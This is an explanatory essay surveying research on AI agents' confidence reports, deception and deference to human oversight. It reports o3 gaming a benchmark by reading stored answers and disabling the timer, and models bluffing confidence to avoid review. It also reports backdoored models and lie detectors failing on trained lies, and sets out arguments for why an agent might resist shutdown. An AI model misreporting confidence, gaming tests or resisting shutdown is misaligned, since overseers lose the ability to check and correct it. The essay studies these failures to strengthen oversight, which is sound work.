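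Liu and colleagues did not measure confidence, so their results cannot show how many of these agents would have reported doubt if asked. The results do show that skill at a task and skill at declining it are largely separate. When a model succeeded on one version of a pair, it was, if anything, slightly more likely to fail on the other. Across generations, Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by abstaining more accurately, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at carrying out tasks and worse at declining them. A designer who replaces an agent with a more capable one therefore has to test again whether the new agent stops when it should.

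## Does a deceptive model give itself away by low confidence?

A merely overconfident agent gains nothing from its error, but a deceptive policy might gain from overstating its confidence. If low confidence triggers a review, the policy can avoid the review by reporting high confidence, whatever it actually expects. Plaut concedes that misaligned agents could do this, and the argument assumes only that acting without review serves the policy's goal.

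The same incentive exists wherever people's own reports decide how likely they are to be checked. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study it for welfare claims, loans and taxes. For example, applicants for Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit, must have less than $2,000 in countable assets, and the agency can verify only a fraction of their claims. An applicant who is willing to misreport compares the possible claims by

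value of a claim = payment − chance of an audit × penalty

and makes the claim with the highest value. Under abstention-based oversight, the stated confidence is the claim. If the overseer reviews every action below 75% and none above it, a misreporting policy will always state more than 75%, because the chance of an audit is then zero. The reviewers will still be busy, but with cases from policies that report their doubts honestly.

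Reviewing some confident actions at random would weaken the policy's incentive to misreport its confidence. If acting without review is worth 1 to the policy and getting caught carries a penalty of 4, reviewing a quarter of the confident actions reduces the expected value of misreporting to 1 − 0.25 × 4 = 0. However, Das and colleagues assume that an audit always exposes a false report and that the penalty matters to whoever made the report. A reviewer may not recognise a harmful change to a program, and it is unclear what would work as a penalty for an AI policy.

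### Can a reputation keep an agent honest?

An agent that wants people to keep using it has some reason not to exaggerate. Arghal, Sarkar and Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model a user who can either do a task herself or pay an agent a smaller fee to try it. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and reports high or low confidence. Some agents always report the truth, and others try to earn as many fees as possible. The user doesn't know which kind of agent she has or how capable it is, and she sees how well it does only if she gives it the task.

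Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by every agent is not an equilibrium, meaning that at least one side would gain by changing its behaviour. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would blame failures on bad luck. An agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task and collect the fee without losing any of her trust.

Concern for its reputation can make an agent bluff less often, but it doesn't stop the bluffing. In a version with two rounds, let δ be the weight that the agent gives to the present fee and 1 − δ the weight it gives to the next one. Suppose a single failure would cost the agent the user's trust, and hard tasks fail 80% of the time. Bluffing on every hard task pays if

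δ > 0.8 × (1 − δ)

which is true once δ is above about 0.44. A more patient agent still bluffs on some hard tasks, because if it never did, the user would again see failures as bad luck. The more the user trusts the agent, the more often it bluffs, and if its reputation would survive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. This is awkward for an overseer who plans to relax supervision as an agent builds up a good record.

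Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent and told it its true chance of success on each task, so ordinary overconfidence could not explain a false report. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It bluffed less than the theory predicts, apparently because it underestimated the user's trust. When the user was certain to accept a confident report, the model estimated the chance of acceptance at 68% on average.

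In a second experiment, the model had to estimate its chances of answering multiple-choice maths questions correctly. Asked directly, it stated an average confidence of 82% and got 73% of the questions right. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 to 19 percentage points. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%, accuracy was 87% outside the game and 74% in it, so the error rate among answers that passed a 90% threshold would have been twice as high in the game.

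Knowing about the bluffing helps the user only a little. Arghal and colleagues calculate that the model's behaviour in the first experiment would eliminate 68% of what a user could gain from an honest agent. About 71% of that loss would remain even if the user knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, because she can't tell easy tasks from hard ones when both get the same report.

The model misreported because the researchers placed it in a game that rewarded misreporting. The experiment therefore provides evidence that a model will respond to such an incentive, but little evidence about whether deployed models have one. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback could unintentionally create a similar incentive.

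### Five harmful actions in ten thousand

The model in the game bluffed so often that anyone tracking its results would soon notice. A policy that misreports only when it matters would be much harder to detect.

Suppose a policy takes 10,000 actions and states 99% confidence in each. Five of them are deliberately harmful, and the other 9,995 are 99% reliable. The share of acceptable actions is

9,995 × 0.99 / 10,000 ≈ 98.95%

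which is almost exactly the stated 99%. The overseer would expect about 100 bad actions from an honest policy and about 105 from this one. Since chance alone typically moves such a count by about ten in either direction, the extra five would not stand out. To distinguish 98.95% from 99% with reasonable confidence, the overseer would need about 160,000 checked actions. The policy could also state 98.95% each time and be perfectly calibrated.

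An honest policy would have reported a near-zero probability that the five harmful actions were acceptable, so any threshold would have stopped them. Calibration is averaged over all actions with the same stated confidence, so five false reports among thousands of true ones barely change it. A reviewer who looked at the five actions might recognise the harm immediately, but a random audit of 100 actions has only about a 5% chance of including any of them.

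If the overseer had asked only how likely each action was to achieve the policy's goal, the policy could have truthfully answered 99% for all 10,000 actions.

### Lies, false beliefs and open disobedience

Whether a signal can expose a harmful policy depends on what the policy is hiding. Suppose a coding agent deletes the failing tests and writes "The bug is fixed." *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. By this definition, the agent is lying if it believes the bug is still there. If training has led it to believe that a clean test report means a fixed bug, the statement is false but sincere. The agent could also write "I deleted the failing tests, so the report is clean." That statement is true, and the agent is pursuing the wrong goal openly.

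Asking the deceptive agent how likely its statement is to be true could expose the lie, because the agent believes something that contradicts what it wrote. The sincere agent would give a high probability because it believes its statement. The open agent would also give a high probability, correctly.

### Belief in an answer and commitment to defending it

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models assign low probabilities to their own deceptive answers in *Confidently Deceptive*. They point out that "confidence" can mean either *belief*, which is how likely the speaker thinks a statement is to be true, or *commitment*, which is how firmly the speaker would defend it. The two normally go together in an honest speaker, but a liar can have high commitment and low belief.

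After each answer, the models rated both on ten-category scales. The belief scale ran from "almost certainly incorrect" to "almost certainly correct", and the researchers converted each category to a number between 0.05 and 0.95.

The main tests used three open-weight models, Qwen3-32B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-20B. The test items were 100 two-option ethical dilemmas from ThoughtCrime, 300 scenarios from DeceptionBench in which a model is under pressure or has conflicting motives, and 334 items from MASK about known facts or disinformation. Some prompts asked only for an answer, some asked for a persuasive correct answer, and others asked for a false answer, with different instructions about how convincing it should sound.

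Another model, GPT-5-Nano, read each question, the model's written reasoning, its answer and a reference answer. It marked the answer as deceptive only if it found clear evidence of an attempt to mislead. Ordinary errors and openly harmful advice did not count. Its labels mostly matched those of human annotators, but it agreed with three other AI judges on only 70% to 82% of a sample of 600 answers.

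When Qwen and GLM were not asked for a false answer, the judge still marked about half of their answers on DeceptionBench and between 19% and 28% on MASK as deceptive. In one scenario, Qwen played a salesperson who had to make customers believe that a counterfeit luxury product was authentic. It proposed descriptions that would suggest authenticity without claiming it outright. It rated its commitment to this answer at 0.75 and its belief in it at 0.05.

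This pattern was common. Under the plain prompt on DeceptionBench, belief averaged 0.35 for Qwen's deceptive answers and 0.81 for its other answers. Commitment differed much less, averaging 0.56 for deceptive answers and 0.74 for the others.

Asad and colleagues measured how well each score separated deceptive answers from the rest when nobody had asked the model for a falsehood. They also tested the average probability of the tokens (words and word pieces) the model wrote. The table gives the AUROC for each score, with low scores counted as signs of deception.

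| Model and benchmark | Stated belief | Commitment | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, DeceptionBench | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-32B, MASK | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, DeceptionBench | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, MASK | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, DeceptionBench | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MASK | 0.68 | 0.54 | not measured |

For Qwen and GLM, stated belief was the best of these scores on both benchmarks. Token probability was weaker and varied more, although it did best for GPT-OSS on DeceptionBench. GPT-OSS rarely deceived without being told to, so its results rest on only 24 to 33 deceptive answers per benchmark.

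When the researchers combined all the prompts, including those that asked for falsehoods, the AUROC for stated belief reached 0.99 on ThoughtCrime. This higher figure is less informative because almost all the deceptive answers on ThoughtCrime came from prompts that asked for them. A score based only on which prompt the model had received would have done nearly as well.

However, the prompt alone did not explain the low ratings. Asad and colleagues showed Qwen and GLM their own answers in a new conversation, without the original instructions. The average belief in answers that had been deceptive under the plain prompt was between 0.16 and 0.56, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the other answers.

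Training that made Qwen behave worse didn't make its belief ratings less useful either. The training used almost 22,000 examples of choosing the unethical option, none of which mentioned confidence. On answers that were deceptive both before and after this training, commitment rose by about 0.10 under the plain prompt, while belief hardly changed. When shown one of its deceptive answers and one of its honest ones, the model picked the deceptive one as the answer it would give much more often than before. It still recognised at least 95% of its deceptive answers as deceptive.

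Overseers should therefore ask specifically about truth, since a general question about confidence may be taken as a question about commitment. People also seem to respond to commitment. When annotators compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt without seeing the ratings, in 78% of cases they said they would be more likely to follow the one rated higher for commitment.

### Why would a deceptive model admit its doubts?

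These results seem to contradict the strategic argument, because the models could have rated their false answers as true and didn't. The simplest explanation is that they had no reason to, since a low rating had no consequences and a model told to write a falsehood was following its instructions when it rated the answer as false.

One of the prompts did push for higher ratings, with instructions to give a false answer, express maximum certainty, and report the highest confidence category the model could justify. On ThoughtCrime, Qwen's average commitment was 0.85 with this prompt and 0.44 with one that requested only a falsehood that seemed honest. Its belief stayed between 0.05 and 0.07. This may not show that belief ratings are hard to inflate, because the form labelled the commitment rating "Confidence" and the belief rating "Truth Confidence", so the models may have applied the instruction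 mainly to commitment.

It is also unclear what the belief rating measured in some scenarios. Qwen's answer about the counterfeit product was a sales strategy, which can't be true or false the way a statement about birds can. The rating of "almost certainly incorrect" may have meant that the strategy was wrong to use. That would also be useful for an overseer to know, but it is different from a belief about facts.

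The labels are also biased towards deception that is easy to see. The judge had access to the model's reasoning and marked unclear cases as not deceptive. If a model wrote in its reasoning that an answer was false, the judge was more likely to label the answer deceptive, and the model was probably also more likely to rate it as false. Deception that left no trace in the reasoning would have counted as honest. So belief ratings are most clearly useful when an overseer can't read the model's reasoning. There is little evidence that they reveal deception the reasoning conceals.

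Even a good score would lead to many unnecessary reviews if deception is rare. A score that catches 80% of deceptive answers while flagging 20% of honest ones would have an AUROC of roughly 0.88. Applied to the 10,000 actions in the earlier example, it would catch four of the five harmful ones and send about 2,000 harmless ones to a reviewer. That might be acceptable for actions that could do great damage, but it is much more work than reading five reports.

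Asad and colleagues describe belief ratings as a diagnostic, not a robust safeguard. They acknowledge that they did not test models trained to manipulate the ratings, which is the case the strategic argument is about.

### False answers that models rate as true

Asad and colleagues also studied models with *backdoors*, which behave differently when their input contains a particular trigger. Other researchers had trained these models to answer yes-or-no questions falsely if the user's message contained a female name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. Six of the twelve combinations of model and trigger worked well enough to study. They produced 877 false answers with usable ratings.

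With the female name as the trigger, Gemma-3-27B gave its false answers an average belief of 0.84, and Qwen2.5-72B gave its false answers 0.87. Without the trigger, Qwen2.5-72B gave its correct answers 0.89, almost the same. For Qwen2.5-72B with this trigger, the AUROC was 0.53 for belief, 0.50 for commitment and 0.45 for token probability, so none of the scores did noticeably better than chance.

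In the other five combinations, belief separated false answers from correct ones with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.85. Token probability often did better, reaching 0.98 in one case, but it was weak at detecting deception by ordinary Qwen. An overseer therefore can't assume that a score that detects one kind of false answer will detect another.

These models may not have been lying. They usually treated the false answer as correct in their reasoning, and GPT-5-Nano marked only 11% to 25% of the false answers in the six combinations as deceptive. If training changed what a model takes to be true, its high belief rating is sincere. The same may be true of the invented facts for which Mason and Anand found high stated confidence. In both cases, asking the model whether it believes its answer won't expose the error, so the answer has to be checked against the facts.

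### Can other detectors find a lie that training has taught?

Cooney and colleagues noticed that this problem affects much of the research on lie detection. To test a detector, researchers often train a model to make false statements and treat these as lies. But a model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may say it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models that other researchers had released, and found limited evidence that the models believed anything different from what they said.

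They therefore tested detectors in two settings. In the first, they prompted 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, either to answer trivia questions honestly or to lie. For each model, they used only questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which suggests that it knew the truth.

In the second, they trained 13 models with hidden behaviours, all based on Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B. One kind of model invents academic citations when asked about AI safety. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English, and a third believes the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender. To create each behaviour, the researchers described it in a prompt, collected the model's responses, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and trained the model on the corrected responses without the prompt.

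They kept only examples in which the model's reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, then checked whether the belief also affected tasks outside the training data. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, for example, the model that believed the user was a woman chose the feminine form, "je suis allée". Across such tasks, models with a belief about gender acted on it 60% of the time if based on Qwen 3.5 and 78% if based on Qwen 3.6.

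None of the four detectors uses stated confidence:

- A reasoning judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning and answer and decides whether it lied.
- A probe, which is a simple classifier, looks for signs of dishonesty in the model's internal activations while it writes the answer.
- A "Did-You-Lie" probe examines the activations when the model answers yes or no to the question of whether it has just lied.
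- An unrelated-questions classifier uses the probabilities of yes and no in answers to 50 questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie.

Results are in *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies that a detector catches and the share of honest answers that it clears. Guessing gives 0.5. The three detectors that don't read the reasoning had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 when a prompt made the base models lie. On the models trained to lie, the first probe fell to 0.52, the Did-You-Lie probe to 0.65 and the unrelated-questions classifier to 0.50. The reasoning judge scored 0.82.

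Part of this fall occurred because the thresholds were too high for these lies. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was still 0.75 for both probes, so lies tended to score as more suspicious than honest answers. But the researchers had set each threshold in advance, to flag 1% of ordinary responses, and too many lies scored below it. An overseer would have the same problem, because they would have no examples of a new model's real lies to help them choose a better threshold.

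The fall also seems to be partly due to a change in the kind of lie, not just to training. When a prompt told an ordinary model to hide a belief about the user's gender, the first probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were already close to chance. They seem to have learned to recognise lies about trivia. The Did-You-Lie probe still scored 0.85 on these prompted lies, so its later fall probably came from the training.

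The reasoning judge's 0.82 partly reflects how the test examples were chosen. To show that the models believed the opposite of what they told users, Cooney and colleagues selected examples where the model had written out its belief in its reasoning, which the judge then read. The test therefore excluded models that lied without writing down what they believed. In the trivia tests, the researchers didn't tell models to hide anything from someone reading their reasoning, so the judge's good results there don't show how it would do against a model that tried to.

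This problem is hard to avoid because showing that a model believes something other than what it says is a form of lie detection, so researchers can build tests only from lies they can already detect in some way. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, such as being at least 95% sure that it doesn't believe it has a particular goal. They think detectors could more plausibly serve as one source of evidence in a wider audit.

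Nobody asked these 13 models to rate the truth of their denials, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. But the models had learned to deny their hidden behaviour when asked, and it would be surprising if they then rated those denials as almost certainly false. Qwen and GLM, whose belief ratings exposed their deception, had not been trained this way.

### When the model says that the user would disapprove

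Some models have gone against a user's wishes without hiding it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, cheated on programming tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked it to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Instead of doing the calculation, o3's program searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer, which was already stored there, and returned it. The program also disabled part of the timing system, which made it appear almost infinitely fast. A comment in the code openly explained the shortcut.

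METR then asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten.

An agent can report doubt about whether an action will work or about what the user wants, but neither would have led to a review here. METR did not measure o3's confidence, but the trick worked, and a model could reasonably be sure that it would. There was also no sign that o3 doubted what the user wanted, because it knew the user did not want this. An agent that is sure the user would disapprove can pass a threshold for value uncertainty, unless the overseer asks for the probability of approval and sets the threshold on that.

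Telling the model what the user wanted made little difference. On one task, METR added an instruction either to solve the problem in the intended way or not to cheat, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of the 20 attempts with each instruction. When the prompt said the task would help scientists whose research had real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, although METR thinks it could probably tell that the situation was artificial.

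Asking a model directly whether its plan fits the user's intention takes little effort, and in the case of the graphics program it would have caught the problem every time. But on some other tasks, o3 consistently answered that its cheating fit the user's intention. It may have seen the task as a game in which finding loopholes was allowed, or it may have given a false answer, and we can't tell which from its replies alone.

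How often the problem arises also depends heavily on the task. In one set of METR's tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. In another set, it cheated more than 43 times as often, perhaps because it could see the whole scoring program. On one task in that set, it eventually cheated in every run.

METR considers the openness fortunate and warns that developers could easily destroy it. If they penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, training will discourage cheating somewhat but also reward cheating that the monitor misses. The same would apply to the question about the user's intention. If answering "no" led to a review and a lower reward, training would favour "yes" and give the model an incentive to misreport, which o3 apparently lacked. METR suggests that developers who detect a hack in training could fix the flaw in the scoring program instead of punishing the model, although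 this is harder.

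## Does an agent defer if it is unsure what people want?

In METR's tests, o3 could say that a user would disapprove of its plan and still carry it out. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have studied a different kind of agent, whose only aim is to give people what they want but which doesn't know exactly what that is. Building in this value uncertainty gives the agent its own reason to ask for help, because the answer would bring it closer to its aim.

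### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when such an agent would let a person switch it off. The agent is considering an action that is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution over its possible values. It can do one of three things:

- Act at once, which is worth U. This covers any way of bypassing the person, such as disabling the off switch.
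- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the action and let the person decide. The person can allow it, for a value of U, or switch the agent off, for a value of 0.

The agent counts the person's payoff as its own. Without asking, the best it can do on average is max(E[U], 0), because it acts if it expects the action to be good and switches itself off otherwise. A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring yields max(U, 0) every time. On average,

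E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

because max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0. If the agent thinks that U could be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better. For an agent that would otherwise act, the gain is the average harm it expects the person to prevent.

If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

E[max(U, 0)] = μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ)

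where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. With a mean of 1, acting at once is worth 1. The last column of the table drops the assumption of a rational person and supposes that the person gives the wrong answer at a fixed rate.

| Standard deviation | Value of deferring | Gain over acting | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 22% |
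| 1 | 1.08 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | almost 0 | almost 0% |

These gains depend only on what the agent believes. Suppose the true U is −5. An agent whose belief has a standard deviation of 2 defers, and the person stops it. If the standard deviation is 0.1, −5 is sixty standard deviations below the mean, so the agent expects to gain practically nothing by asking. The slightest drawback, such as a second's delay, is then enough to make it act without asking, even though asking would have prevented a loss of 5 for the person.

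Designers can't solve this by making the agent as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Any more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many options.

### Where should the doubt come from?

Designers usually give an agent an explicit objective, and an agent that takes it literally has no uncertainty about what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that the agent instead treat the objective as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

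Their example is a robot that has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. Its designer, Alice, expects only grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that doesn't account for lava. If the robot follows that function literally, it may go straight across any lava it meets. But a reward function that penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour everywhere Alice tested the robot, so her choice of reward is no evidence that lava is acceptable.

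To formalise this, they assume that a designer is more likely to choose a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in training:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

Here β expresses how good the designer is at writing reward functions. The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer the probability of each possible true reward from the stated reward. If two candidates are equally likely beforehand and the agent can't distinguish them in the training situations, they remain equally likely.

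A robot that is unsure about the value of lava may still cross it. Suppose it thinks that crossing a square of lava could be worth −10, 0 or 10, with equal probability, and that a shortcut across the square saves 2 points. The average value of the lava is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the path that does best under the worst plausible reward function. In the worst case, the shortcut scores 8 points less than going around, so the robot goes around.

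They tested this on simulated maps where lava covered 5% of the squares, while the training maps had none. Their agent avoided lava much more reliably than one that took the reward literally. This was true even when the agent had no label for lava and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had never seen lava and sometimes mistook it for the target.

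The same reasoning would help the coding agent. Suppose a user told the agent to make the tests pass before it could edit them. That instruction fits both "write working code" and "produce a clean report". An agent that reasoned this way would become unsure which the user meant as soon as it gained permission to edit the tests, which is when it should ask.

However, the true objective, or something close to it, has to be among the candidates. An agent that can't represent "working code" separately from the test results would have nothing to be unsure about. Worst-case planning also makes an agent avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold that Alice didn't anticipate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the agent will need to use its uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions.

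### What if the person is wrong?

The guarantee in the off-switch game assumes that the person always chooses correctly. If the person is wrong 10% of the time in the example with a mean of 1, the gain from deferring falls from 0.40 to 0.22 at a standard deviation of 2. At a standard deviation of 1, the gain falls from 0.08 to −0.03, so the agent acts without asking.

A fixed error rate is a simplification. In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but they also conclude that an agent needs more doubt to defer to a less reliable person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that an agent overseen by an imperfectly rational person will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

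Real reviewers can be far less reliable than this. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a reviewer stops 13.6% of harmful actions and allows all good ones, the gain from deferring at a standard deviation of 2 falls from 0.40 to about 0.05. An agent that knows this has little reason to interrupt a person for review.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue that robots should sometimes disobey. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. In their model, a person gives orders and the robot uses them to infer what she wants. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. As the robot learns her preferences, it becomes less obedient, until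 it follows only the orders that are best for her.

Acting without asking can serve even a perfectly rational person when each side knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent has code that will delete some files. The agent knows whether the code is for version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, but only the user knows which version the computer runs. On a version 1.0 computer, running the matching code is worth 3, and running the newer code is worth −5 because it crashes the computer. If the agent always asks, a user with version 1.0 doesn't know which code the agent has. Allowing it would be worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. If the agent runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, she gets the 3 from the older code and can still prevent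 a crash by refusing the newer code.

The case for disobedience depends on the robot having a correct model of people. Suppose a person cares about noise, but the robot can represent only speed and cost. Her orders to take a quieter route will look like mistakes, and the robot may override them. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that lacked some of the relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had followed every order. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones, so Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of too many features.

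They also propose a way for the robot to check its model of the person's preferences. The robot obeys the first few orders regardless, but it estimates the preferences from each order separately and notes whether it would have followed that order. With their method of estimation, it should nearly always agree, because almost any single order makes sense under some set of preferences. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. In simulations where the model was missing features, a trial period of ten orders was enough to improve the robot's results.

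### Doubt about the wrong thing

An agent can be unsure about one part of its objective and completely wrong about another. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this with a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) Whether a risky action is good depends on θ, a fact about the person's preferences that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the agent believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

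The faulty agent is unsure about θ, as the proposal requires. But it thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes the action whatever the person says. When θ is 1, the true result is −50. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the average by 2.5, which is more than the person can make up in all the other cases.

A shutdown command doesn't help if the agent can decide whether to follow it. The faulty agent values shutdown at 0 and carrying on at 2 or more, so it ignores the command. If the programmers instead hard-code the agent to always obey the command, the person can order the safe action and shut down any agent that does something else. The average result is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

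Even that rule fails if the faulty agent can avoid situations in which the command works. Rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, because agents without the fault would then shut down too and do nothing useful. Carey also considers compensating the agent for whatever it would lose by shutting down, but the agent would still avoid the command if it could gain even slightly by doing so.

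Milli and colleagues' check would miss some errors of this kind. In another of Carey's examples, the agent treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always orders the good one, so the agent's predictions appear perfect. After the trial period ends, the agent performs the bad one every time.

Carey concludes that people need a small shutdown module that they can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. This is consistent with the theorem about the off-switch game, which assumes that the agent has drawn the right conclusions from its evidence. But people need an off switch most when something in the agent has gone wrong, possibly including the part that is supposed to make it defer.

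*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives another example. An AI programmed to pursue people's preferences plans to fill the universe with paperclips in their favourite colour, and is unsure only which colour that is. It has a reason to ask about the colour, but not about whether people want paperclips at all.

### What if the agent can learn without deferring?

Even an agent that is unsure about the right things may have something better to do than defer. This objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and *updated deference* sets it out. Suppose an agent considers three objectives equally likely to be the true one. If it pursues the right one, the result is worth 1, and if it pursues a wrong one, the result is worth 0. People know which is right but are less capable, so if the agent lets them switch it off and take over, the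 result is worth 0.6. The agent compares

- guessing now: 1/3
- letting people switch it off: 0.6
- staying on, learning the right objective by watching people, and then pursuing it: close to 1

An agent that is unsure what people want does better by deferring than by guessing, but it does better still by learning what they want. It therefore has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is unsure, because it expects to learn more later. In the off-switch game, the agent can't learn without deferring, since the person's decision is its only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

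An agent defers only because it thinks that people's behaviour reflects the true objective, which means that it can also learn about the objective from that behaviour. Making the agent believe that it can't learn this way would therefore remove its reason to defer. If it believes that nothing could ever reveal the true objective, it will pursue the average of the remaining candidates as if that were a fixed objective.

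A defender of the proposal can reply that an agent no longer needs to defer once it has learned what people want. *updated deference* accepts this if designers know how to specify the agent's initial beliefs so that the evidence leads it to the right objective, but doubts that anyone knows how. With even a small error in a critical part of those beliefs, the agent will finish learning, settle on a mistaken objective and treat further correction as interference. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely designers are to get the initial beliefs right. The argument is strongest for very capable agents, because an agent that can learn little without asking still has a reason to ask.

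*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions the assumptions about how the agent reasons. An agent might not value learning. The usual proof that free information is worth having applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are sure they will update their beliefs correctly, and designers may not end up with such an agent. Even an agent that values learning might not be certain that a person's response will reveal what the person prefers. For example, a reviewer might click "approve" out of habit.

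### Asking without doubt about preferences

An agent can also learn to ask because it benefits from asking. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, add a layer of control to an existing policy without changing the policy itself. At every step, the policy proposes an action. The AI side of the layer then chooses "play" or "ask" while a person simultaneously chooses "trust" or "oversee". The person can replace the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the person oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead, so the person can't override an AI that chooses to play.

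Their main theorem says that if switching from "ask" to "play" in some situation benefits the AI, it does not harm the person. It needs two conditions. The interaction must be a *Markov potential game*, which means that whenever one side changes its policy, its own gain or loss equals the change in a single function shared by both sides. The person's expected total reward is then

person's value = shared function + a part that depends only on the AI's policy

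The other condition, the *ask-burden assumption*, is that this second part doesn't fall when the AI plays instead of asking. If playing benefits the AI, the shared function doesn't fall either, so the person can't be worse off.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the AI and the person the same reward, which makes the theorem trivial because whatever benefits one benefits the other. Overman and Bayati's shared reward penalises actions listed as unsafe and includes a small penalty for asking and for overseeing. They also prove that if any combination of policies avoids every unsafe action, one of those combinations does so with the least oversight, and neither side can improve on it by changing only its own policy without making the combination unsafe.

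The guarantee weakens quickly if the two sides' rewards differ. If each side's reward can differ from the shared one by up to κ per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, then a switch to "play" that benefits the AI can cost the person up to

4κ / (1 − γ)

With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 40. Overman and Bayati's first experiment also used γ = 0.99, and its penalty for an unsafe action was 50.

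In that experiment, a policy trained on a map of grass and dirt encountered lava. The simulated person could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the target, and corrected the policy by picking a safe action at random. After 2,500 rounds of training, the share of unsafe actions had fallen from about 15% to zero, and the AI eventually asked in 28% of steps. But the AI learned where to ask by being penalised for entering the lava. Alice's robot had the harder task of avoiding lava without ever having been penalised for entering it.

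The second experiment used the 144 simulated tool-use tasks from Bonagiri and colleagues' study of quitting, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Overman and Bayati turned each task into a small decision problem and trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one to act as the AI and one as the human. On 30 tasks held back from training, the AI asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. The model acting as the human oversaw 99.8% of the risky points and 2.7% of the safe ones.

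This is much better than any of the methods did in CoinRun, and it carried over to new tasks. But the researchers had marked the risky points in advance, and asking the simulated overseer always prevented the harm. The results show that if training penalises the right mistakes, a model can learn when to ask. Because asking is also penalised, the AI will learn not to ask about deleting tests if the list of unsafe actions leaves that out.

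### What does Plaut's reply concede?

Overman and Bayati say their method is for cooperative agents and complements methods for monitoring hostile ones. Plaut similarly proposes agent-requested supervision as part of training an agent to be unsure of its objective, not as a way to catch an agent that is already misaligned. Plaut says this training can continue after deployment.

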